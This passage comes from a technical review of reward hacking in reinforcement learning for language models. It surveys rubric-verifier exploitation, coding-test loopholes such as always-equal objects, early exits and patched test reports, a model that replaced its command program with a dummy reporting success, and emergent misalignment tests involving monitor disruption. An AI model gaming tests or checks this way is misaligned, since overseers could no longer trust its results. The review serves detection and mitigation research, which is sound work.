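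They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward of every answer is known, because the outcome depends on which answers the policy goes on to produce. They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward model, or using it to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness in the results. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough of these measurements to show that the bias was gone.

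## Checking whether a component's own rise was earned

Even when a component log shows that the goal term accounts for the whole rise in total reward, the policy may not have improved at the task. The reward for the simulated claw that hovered in front of the camera had only a goal term, so splitting it by component would have attributed the entire rise to grasping.

The policy's behaviour can raise a goal term along two causal paths:

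- behaviour → completed task → score
- behaviour → fooled or altered measurement → score

The claw is meant to earn reward by gripping the object, but it can also earn it by only appearing on camera to grip it. A model rewarded for writing code that passes tests is meant to write a working program, but it may edit the test files instead. Both the intended and unintended methods raise the same number, and an answer can combine them, for example by becoming more accurate and also sounding more confident.

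### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent only on the effects of its actions along the intended path. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from the agent's action through parts of the environment to its reward. A part of the environment is called delicate if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and an agent could easily manipulate it. A person's political beliefs are delicate in this sense, and the program that computes the reward can be too. The agent can have an incentive to control a delicate part only if some path leads from its action through that part to the reward.

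The method changes how the designers compute the reward and leaves the environment unchanged. Let Z be the delicate part and a the agent's action.

- ordinary objective: the reward for a, with Z as a leaves it
- path-specific objective: the reward for a, with Z as a default action would have left it

Under the path-specific objective, the agent gains nothing by changing Z.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives 1 point. The short way gives 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short way and gets 10. The path-specific objective scores every action as if the person were still there, in which case the short way gives nothing, so the agent goes the long way and gets 1. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It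 can respond to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

Holding the scorer fixed stops a model from raising its reward by changing the scorer, but not by exploiting weaknesses the scorer already has. For a coding model, a simple version would be to restore the original test files before running the tests, so that editing them doesn't raise the reward. A program can still pass by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Similarly, a flattering answer can exploit a judge's existing weakness without changing the judge.

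Farquhar and colleagues point out further limits. Someone has to draw the graph and decide which parts are delicate. When decisions extend over several steps, designers can't identify the path-specific effect from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or extra assumptions.

Removing the incentive doesn't prevent side effects either. In a second experiment, a simulated system recommended articles to users who grew more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is hard to damage by accident, which is difficult to prove.

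### A second scorer

If designers can't block the unintended path, they can score the same outputs again with a better scorer and compare the two curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model as the better scorer because human judges would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

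*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for rubric rewards, which developers use where no program can check the answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question. One criterion might be "lists at least three symptoms". An AI model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met. When every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all criteria.

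Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each subject had one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any difference between the verifier's and the panel's scores therefore comes from the judges.

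On answers from before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on about 92% in both subjects.

In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. The training score peaked at or near the end of the run. So by the panel's standard, the policy earned part of the early rise in its training score, but not the later rise.

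### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues also measure what the model is learning at a given point in training. Every 25 steps, they find the criteria that the training verifier marks as met but didn't at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share, by weight, of these criteria that all three panel judges reject.

Suppose five criteria are newly credited in answers about treating a burn.

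| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel judges who accept it | Counts as exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | 5 | 3 | no |
| Warns against putting butter on it | 5 | 3 | no |
| Lists three signs of infection | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Explains why ice can damage the skin | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | 1 | no |

The rejected criteria have a combined weight of 7 out of 20, so the exploitation rate is 35%. If two rejections were enough, the last criterion would also count, and the rate would be 50%.

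The next table gives the rates on 300 held-out questions per subject.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier's rates start high even though false credits made up only 10% of its medical judgements before training. One reason is that new credits include only criteria marked as met, so the many criteria that both sides reject are not counted. Training also favours answers that the verifier marks too generously.

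The rate of false credits can rise even if their number doesn't. If 39 of 100 new credits are false early on and 39 of 60 are false later, the rate goes from 39% to 65% only because real improvements have become rarer. But Mahmoud and colleagues report that training produced more of the same failures, so rarer improvements are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase of about 25 points in medicine.

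HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides a separate check. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says this run lost 25% of its gain, but its figures give 19%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at the end.

The false credits fall into three groups of similar size:

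- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the verifier accepts some of them, such as two signs of infection instead of three.
- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The answer never makes the required point, but the verifier infers it. For example, the answer warns against ice without explaining why.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The verifier accepts a related idea, or any mention of the right topic.

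The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. An AI model sorted the 53,447 cases, so the exact percentages matter less than the similarity between the verifiers.

### The self-internalization gap

Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no judge and compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt.

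At each checkpoint, they show the policy the question and the rubric and sample ten answers. They then compute the average log-probability per token that the same policy gives those answers when it sees only the question, and subtract the average when it also sees the rubric:

gap = (log-probability without the rubric) − (log-probability with the rubric)

If the average is −0.6 without the rubric and −0.4 with it, the gap is −0.2. If the average without the rubric rises to −0.5 and the other stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. On average the gap can't be above zero, and its negative is an estimate of the KL divergence between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

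This depends on the policy writing good answers when it sees the rubric. With the rubric in its prompt, the policy scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions before any training, about twice the best score that the weak-verifier run reached without the rubric. The score with the rubric stayed high throughout the run, so worse comparison answers don't explain why the gap closed.

Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlation, since rising curves correlate even when they are unrelated. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, when the panel's score also levelled off, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

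In a comparison of three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap is a good guide to when to stop, but in these runs stopping late lowered the panel's score only slightly.

### Judges without the rubric

The self-internalization gap and the panel both use the rubric as the standard, so neither can reveal a fault in the rubric. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

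In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The table shows the average ratings judges gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
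| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose too. Even a verifier that applied these rubrics perfectly would reward much of this change.

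The judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, may have contributed to the result. Judges with other instructions might have minded the extra length less. Still, the same pattern appeared in weaker form on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 even though the trained model's HealthBench score had gone up. The trained model came closest to matching the original in the science run with the strong verifier, but it won only 37.6% of comparisons there.

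### Why the panel is not ground truth

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their AI judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. The table gives macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones. (100 is perfect agreement.)

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong verifier | 80.2 | 80.1 |
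| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, and the weak one was only four to six points behind, so on these answers the panel was not much more accurate than the verifiers it was supposed to check. But the answers came from GPT-4 models that nobody had trained against either verifier. Training steers a policy towards its own verifier's mistakes, so the weak verifier was probably less accurate on the trained policy's answers, which the experts didn't mark.

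Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a single accepting judge removes a criterion from the count. The rates are lower bounds only if the unanimous rejections are correct. The three judges could share a blind spot, or all be too strict about the same kind of wording.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) argues that the shape of the curves can show reward hacking even if the reference judge is biased. The paper reports training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. On a hard version of HealthBench, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. If the reference judge were always too strict by the same amount, its whole curve would be lower, but that bias couldn't make the curve turn down while the training judge's curve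 rose.

The argument fails if the reference judge's errors change along with the policy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the judge scores long answers too low and the answers keep getting longer, its scores can fall with no loss of quality.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by introducing the error themselves. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add half a point to an AI judge's score whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They log the judge's score and the bonus separately. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the judge's own score levelled off or fell.

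On instruction-following tasks, policies began exploiting particular words around step 116, a special format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. The features they exploited sooner were more common in good answers early in training, as the covariance relation would predict. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a bonus.

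*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The decision depends on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out which ones determined each decision. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of necessary features that the model cited).

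One of their flawed verifiers checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. If three features determine it, citing exactly those three gets the maximum score under both this verifier and the true reward. Adding five irrelevant features leaves the verifier's score unchanged, but lowers precision to 3/8 and the true reward to about 0.55.

The policy learned to pad its explanations in this way. After 150 training steps, the flawed verifier's score was 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.871. The true reward doesn't use an AI judge, so a judge's preferences can't explain the difference. Training on the flawed verifier also did worse than training on the true reward in all ten repeat comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven, although the size of the loss varied.

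But imperfect verifiers don't always lead to hacking. When an AI judge replaced the exact check in the same task, training did no measurable harm. The model learned almost nothing from a verifier that checked only the final decision, because the model nearly always got that decision right. In 137 of 150 steps, all rollouts in a group earned the same reward, so the optimiser had nothing to learn from.

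### Coding tests and early signs of hacking

In coding, passing a set of tests stands in for writing a correct program, and a fuller set of tests can serve as the reference. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on competition problems whose tests had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail, or add a file that changes the test report.

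The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. On the full tests it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

Beigi and colleagues wanted to know what the model was learning before it began to cheat often. At each checkpoint, they showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two AI judges scored the replies. The table gives the approximate step at which each score crossed a fixed threshold, along with two events in the training run.

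| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model can assess whether a solution is correct |
| 47 | It can predict whether the tests will accept a solution |
| 100 | Pass rate on the full tests peaks |
| 103 | It can explain how to exploit a loophole |
| 164 | At least 25% of its solutions are hacks, and the rate stays there |

A model that is learning to program would also get better at judging solutions and predicting test results, so those two abilities are weak warning signs. The ability to explain a loophole is a more specific sign. The pass rate on the full tests began to fall about 60 steps before hacking became frequent, so an ordinary comparison of the two pass rates would also have given an early warning.

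The answers to the three questions helped predict how common hacks would become. Checkpoints where fewer than 5% of solutions were hacks, but which scored high on all three questions, averaged 37% hacks 20 steps later. Checkpoints that were already at 15% to 30% hacks but had low scores reached only 25%.

Beigi and colleagues then began using the full tests to reward a model that was already hacking. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes about as well as before. When they restored the flawed tests, the hacking rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They attribute the quick return to the model's remaining knowledge of the loopholes.

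The remaining 3% of hacks may also explain much of it, since words that started out more common in Prime Intellect's experiments also spread faster. Either way, a low hacking rate after the tests are fixed doesn't mean the model has lost the behaviour.

### Whether hacking leads to wider misbehaviour

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack its coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests, a result known as emergent misalignment. Beigi and colleagues found a related pattern across their checkpoints, where scores on the questions about loopholes explained 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. The loophole scores rose about 45 training steps before the misaligned answers did, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

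In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in March 2026 with four open models. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents about the loopholes, and the prompt didn't mention the loopholes.

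In most runs with the prompt, the model learned to hack. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards in four kinds of test.

| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
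| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the misbehaviour comes from one test, and two runs of the same model can differ by 26 points on it. Golechha and colleagues also ran the same training with the loopholes closed. Compared with those runs, average misalignment was clearly higher for the 32B model but less clearly for the 7B model, because it became slightly more misaligned even without hacking. The documents may also be a cause, since they raised misalignment in two of the four models before reinforcement learning began.

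The reproduction used smaller models and a shorter training process than Anthropic's experiment, and it had only three loopholes, which a model can memorise. Some models wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway, so tests that rely on a model's stated reasoning could miss some misalignment.

In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that two models learned to hack but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a broad mix of hackable coding tasks, without documents about the loopholes. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, and it found a way to replace the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also hacked more often in new environments, including a chess task. But their scores on the misalignment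 tests Anthropic had used stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi already sometimes failed before training.

Both models became more broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour, so they are capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their reinforcement learning taught a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition. Alternatively, the artificial documents in the earlier experiments may have led models to associate hacking with a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov also mention simpler explanations, such as too little training or too narrow a range of tasks.

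Across these experiments, models that learn to hack some tests become more likely to hack others, at least when the new tasks resemble the old ones. The evidence for wider misbehaviour is much less consistent, and whether it appears seems to depend on the model and on how it learned about the loopholes.

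## Changing the reward so that auxiliary terms cannot pay alone

When an auxiliary term raises the total reward without improving task performance, the simplest fix is to lower the term's weight. Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, tested this on competition mathematics. They trained three open models for 500 steps with a reward that gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens.

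### Why a lower weight may change little

On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while the correctness score dipped. Correctness then recovered. Under GDPO it kept improving until the end of the run, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about step 400. A temporary drop in the goal term while an auxiliary term rises is therefore not proof of reward hacking. The policy may have learned to write shorter answers before it learned to solve problems within that length.

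Liu and colleagues then varied the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard US school competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase. They attribute this to short answers being much easier to write than correct ones.

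Suppose the model's long responses always exceed the limit, solve a problem 40% of the time, and so earn 0.4 points on average. Short responses that earn 0.5 points for their length do better even if they are always wrong. The next table shows how accurate short responses must be to earn more on average than long ones.

| When the reward pays for length | Weight on length | Short responses earn more if they are right |
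|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | at any rate, even 0% |
| Always | 0.5 | at any rate, even 0% |
| Always | 0.25 | more than 15% of the time |
| Only if the answer is correct | 1 | more than 20% of the time |
| Only if the answer is correct | 0.25 | more than 32% of the time |

If the reward includes a term that rewards short answers whether or not they are correct, a long attempt gets a higher average reward than a short guess only when its success rate exceeds the term's weight. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, even a weight of 0.25 favours guessing. GRPO makes this worse by cancelling the weight whenever all answers in a group are wrong.

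More elaborate ways of setting the weights don't reliably solve this. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine methods for training small models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. Several of the methods adjust the weights during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 53.5% correct when trained on accuracy alone, but at 35.9% when trained on a fixed weighted sum of all three objectives.

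Lu and Jiang count a run as showing interference if one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. Of 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy fell in all 19. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On a Qwen3 model, only the fixed sum showed interference, so a set of weights that works for one model may fail for another. The worst case came from a summarisation task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They scored higher for faithfulness, presumably because such a short text contains little that could be wrong, but their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

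Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, applies the covariance relation. It tracks the covariance between each component and the advantage, and raises a component's weight when its covariance falls below a target. The highest target they tried raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5% in repeated runs. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, and the conciseness score had dropped from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER didn't prevent the collapse in summarisation.

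Their measurements also show that covariance can miss a decline. Under the fixed sum, accuracy had a negative covariance with the total on fewer than 1% of training prompts, yet it fell from a peak of about 50% to 36%. Lu and Jiang note that the relation describes only a single update. It also ignores effects that spread through shared parameters, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

The rule from He and colleagues, which gives more weight to components that vary more relative to their average, improved tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points. But the weighting does not depend on which component is the goal. If half the answers are correct and a tenth are well formatted, the ratios of standard deviation to average are 1 for correctness and 3 for format, so format gets three-quarters of the weight.

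### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

Designers can change when the auxiliary term applies instead of lowering its weight. Liu and colleagues replaced their length reward with one that gives 1 point only if the response is both short and correct. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME and on AMC, an easier competition.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | AMC accuracy | AMC answers over the limit |
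|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% |
| GRPO, always paid for length | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
| GDPO, always paid for length | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
| GRPO, paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% |
| GDPO, paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% |

Training with the original length reward made the model worse at AIME, while training with GDPO and the conditioned reward made it slightly better. With GDPO and the conditioned reward, more answers exceeded the length limit than with the original reward, but far fewer than before training.

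The gain in accuracy is uncertain. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.1% and 57.7% is between one and two problems. On three other benchmarks, conditioning changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.1 points. Under GRPO, it improved accuracy only on AIME. There is stronger evidence that conditioning prevented the rapid early shift towards short answers. The length score no longer rose sharply at the start of training, and correctness dipped only slightly.

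Conditioning also made the weight a more useful control. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily on both AIME and MATH, a broader set of competition problems. This agrees with the calculation above, where a lower weight requires short responses to be more accurate.

A conditioned reward can still rise when accuracy falls. With a weight of 1 on the auxiliary term, a policy that switches from long responses that are 40% correct to short ones that are 25% correct raises its average total reward from 0.4 to 0.5. Conditioning only limits how much accuracy the policy can lose while still increasing its total reward.

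Some auxiliary rewards do little harm even when they don't depend on meeting the main goal. In Liu and colleagues' coding experiments, one reward went to any program that ran without errors, even if it failed the tests. Adding this reward under GDPO cut the share of faulty programs on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of tests passed barely changed (65.8% before, 65.6% after). A program usually has to run before it can pass a test, so the two rewards mostly favour the same programs. On another benchmark, however, the share of tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

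### Verma's search agent

Verma adopted a conditioned reward after a failed run. The 4-billion-parameter search agent had stalled when only exact matches earned reward, so Verma switched to F1, which gives partial credit. This made training more stable, but the agent still relied on memory too often and sometimes ignored its search results.

Verma therefore added the four auxiliary terms described earlier, each of which counted in full whether or not the answer was right. In that run, exact matches on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% by step 1,000.

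Around step 1,302, responses grew so long that the length limit cut them off. Suspecting that this caused the collapse, Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse came back at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the cause was the structure of the reward, and that new weights would only make the agent exploit a different mix of terms. The failed fix is good evidence that the length limit wasn't the main cause, but it doesn't by itself show that the reward's structure was.

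Verma's text and timeline are inconsistent about both the score and how often the agent searched. In the text, the reward is still rising at step 1,302, but the timeline lists the training score as collapsed by then. The timeline also doesn't give the number of questions behind the fall in exact matches. Verma at first compared versions of the agent on about 36 questions per benchmark. With six benchmarks of that size, a fall of 6.9 points would be only about 1.7 standard errors.

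The new reward multiplies the auxiliary terms by a gate that depends on F1:

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·A

where A is the weighted sum of the four auxiliary terms, with penalties counted as negative, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The next table gives the gate's values, with totals for an invented case in which A is 0.4.

| F1 | Gate, F1·σ(F1) | Total without the gate | Total with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
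| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

Without the gate, a completely wrong answer with good grounding earns 0.40, which is more than the 0.30 earned by an answer with an F1 of 0.3 and no auxiliary reward. With the gate, the wrong answer earns 0 and the partly correct one still earns 0.30.

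Verma reports that the hacking stopped. To find out which parts of the new design mattered, Verma changed one at a time, but several of these tests never finished.

| Change to the full design | Status | Verma's description |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only, no auxiliary terms | stopped at about step 600 | collapsed, with needless tool calls |
| No gate | finished | survived, but did worse and declined |
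| Constant gate | finished | worst of the changes to the structure |
| No Clip-Cov (a technique that keeps outputs varied) | finished | survived, but progress was erratic |
| No grounding term | ran out of memory at about step 618 | grounding appears essential |
| No cost penalty | paused at about step 250 | too early to judge |
| No redundancy penalty | not started | no result |

The reward without a gate "survived" here, although it had collapsed in the original run. This may be because this test kept Clip-Cov on. A constant gate only rescales the auxiliary weights, so its poor result would support Verma's view that new weights aren't enough. But the ablation table has no scores, so the size of these differences is unknown.

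The final results don't show how much the gate helped either. In two evaluations, each with 500 questions per benchmark, the best agent averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, one above and one below the 26.8% that the ungated run reached at step 500. Verma hasn't resolved the conflict. In a separate comparison, the agent averaged 28.2%, against 33.9% for a published agent with 3 billion parameters. Two of the scores in that comparison match ones Verma gives elsewhere for a run that tested a new description of the search tool, so they may not measure the gated reward. Verma, a single practitioner working with a small model, explains clearly why a gate should help but provides only weak evidence of how much it did.

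### What a smooth gate adds

Verma argues that the gate has to be smooth because a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, while a hard gate that jumps from 0 to 1 would make the reward discontinuous and the updates unstable.

The reward can include a hard gate, because a policy gradient uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates it. Liu and colleagues' conditioned length reward is a hard gate, and they trained with it successfully.

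A smooth gate can still help, because it grades rollouts more finely. Suppose two answers both have an F1 of 0.3, but only one is well grounded. A hard gate that opens at 0.5 gives both the same total. Verma's gate gives the grounded answer slightly more, which provides a training signal even when no answer in the group reaches 0.5.

The exact formula matters less. As F1 rises from 0 to 1, σ(F1) rises only from 0.50 to 0.73, so the gate is roughly proportional to F1, and multiplying the auxiliary terms by F1 alone would have much the same effect. If the goal term is always 0 or 1, the smooth formula is equivalent to a hard gate with the auxiliary weights multiplied by 0.731.

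The gate also switches off penalties. A wrong answer with an F1 of 0 gets a total of 0 whether the agent searched once or twenty times, so the reward no longer discourages needless searching on questions the agent never gets right. Designers could gate only the positive terms and apply the penalties to every answer, but then a wrong answer would score highest when the agent did as little as possible, and the policy might stop trying on hard questions.

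### What gating costs

A gate gives little or no signal when success is rare. If the policy succeeds in 1% of rollouts, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain a success. In the other groups, a hard gate removes the auxiliary terms, which might have helped the policy find its first successes. Verma warns about this and suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions. The models that learned to write provably correct code depended on partial credit, which a gate requiring complete success would have removed.

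Gating also increases the incentive to exploit the measure of correctness. Under Liu and colleagues' original reward, a short wrong answer earned 1 point if the checker rejected it and 2 if the checker accepted it. Under the conditioned reward, it earns 0 or 2, so fooling the checker now gains 2 points instead of 1. A gate can therefore shift exploitation from the auxiliary terms to the goal term, where component logs can't detect it. Verma's gate depends on F1, so a wrong answer can partly open it by sharing a few words with the reference.

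Conditioning also makes component logs harder to interpret. If a model solves more problems but writes just as many short responses as before, the conditioned length reward rises because more of the short responses are correct. To see what changed, designers need to log the reward along with the share of all responses that are short and the share of correct responses that are short.

### Keeping auxiliary terms within limits

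A gate doesn't suit every auxiliary term. If a penalty for harmful content applied only to correct answers, the policy could produce harmful wrong answers for free. For a term like this, designers can set a limit and maximise the goal term subject to it:

maximise mean(C_goal) while mean(Cᵢ) ≥ θᵢ for every auxiliary term i

Here θᵢ is the lowest acceptable average. (For a cost, the inequality runs the other way.) The usual method gives each auxiliary term a weight μᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, that adjusts itself during training:

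μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + α·(θᵢ − mean(Cᵢ)))

where α is a step size. Suppose the designers require 90% of answers to be well formatted, only 60% are, and α is 0.5. The multiplier grows by 0.15 at each update, so format earns more and more. If the share later reaches 95%, the multiplier shrinks by 0.025 at each update. If it reaches zero, formatting earns nothing, and the policy can't make up for wrong answers with even better formatting.

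*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this approach to GRPO. The paper describes a way to normalise the multipliers so that one constraint can dominate the updates when necessary while training stays stable. When only the format term varies within a group, ordinary GRPO cancels that term's multiplier, just as it cancels a fixed weight.

Limits of this kind apply to averages, while a gate applies to each response. A search agent limited to an average of two tool calls could make four on easy questions and none on hard ones. As with any changing weight, totals from different points in training aren't comparable, so the goal term and each multiplier μᵢ are more informative. If a multiplier keeps growing, the policy still hasn't met the limit.

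In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used limits to stop training from pushing a proxy too far. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's reply overlapped with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures as the true objective.

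When the researchers trained on either reward alone, the true objective rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the turning point a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two points found separately. Limits based on the best pair gave better results than limits based on the separate points.

Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful methods kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring both rewards to reach their proxy points. The best one required each reward to equal its proxy point, so a multiplier could become negative and push down a reward that had gone too high. These methods outperformed ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The constrained method also held up better when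 training lasted three times as long. A version that maximised the weighted sum of the rewards while capping each one did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

The limits have to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, the true objective levelled off early, and when they set them 10% too high, the policy over-optimised the proxies and the true objective got worse. Finding good limits required some access to the true objective, either through several earlier runs or repeated checks during a single run. The experiment used only two rewards and a small model, and it relied on automatic measures instead of human judgement.

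Later tests have been less encouraging. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model with a single learned reward, using a larger reward model to stand in for the true objective. The constraint kept the training reward near its limit, but the larger model's score continued to change. Many policies can earn the same proxy score, so the quality of the answers can change even while that score holds steady. Dai and colleagues also found the training unstable, though they were comparing it with their own method.

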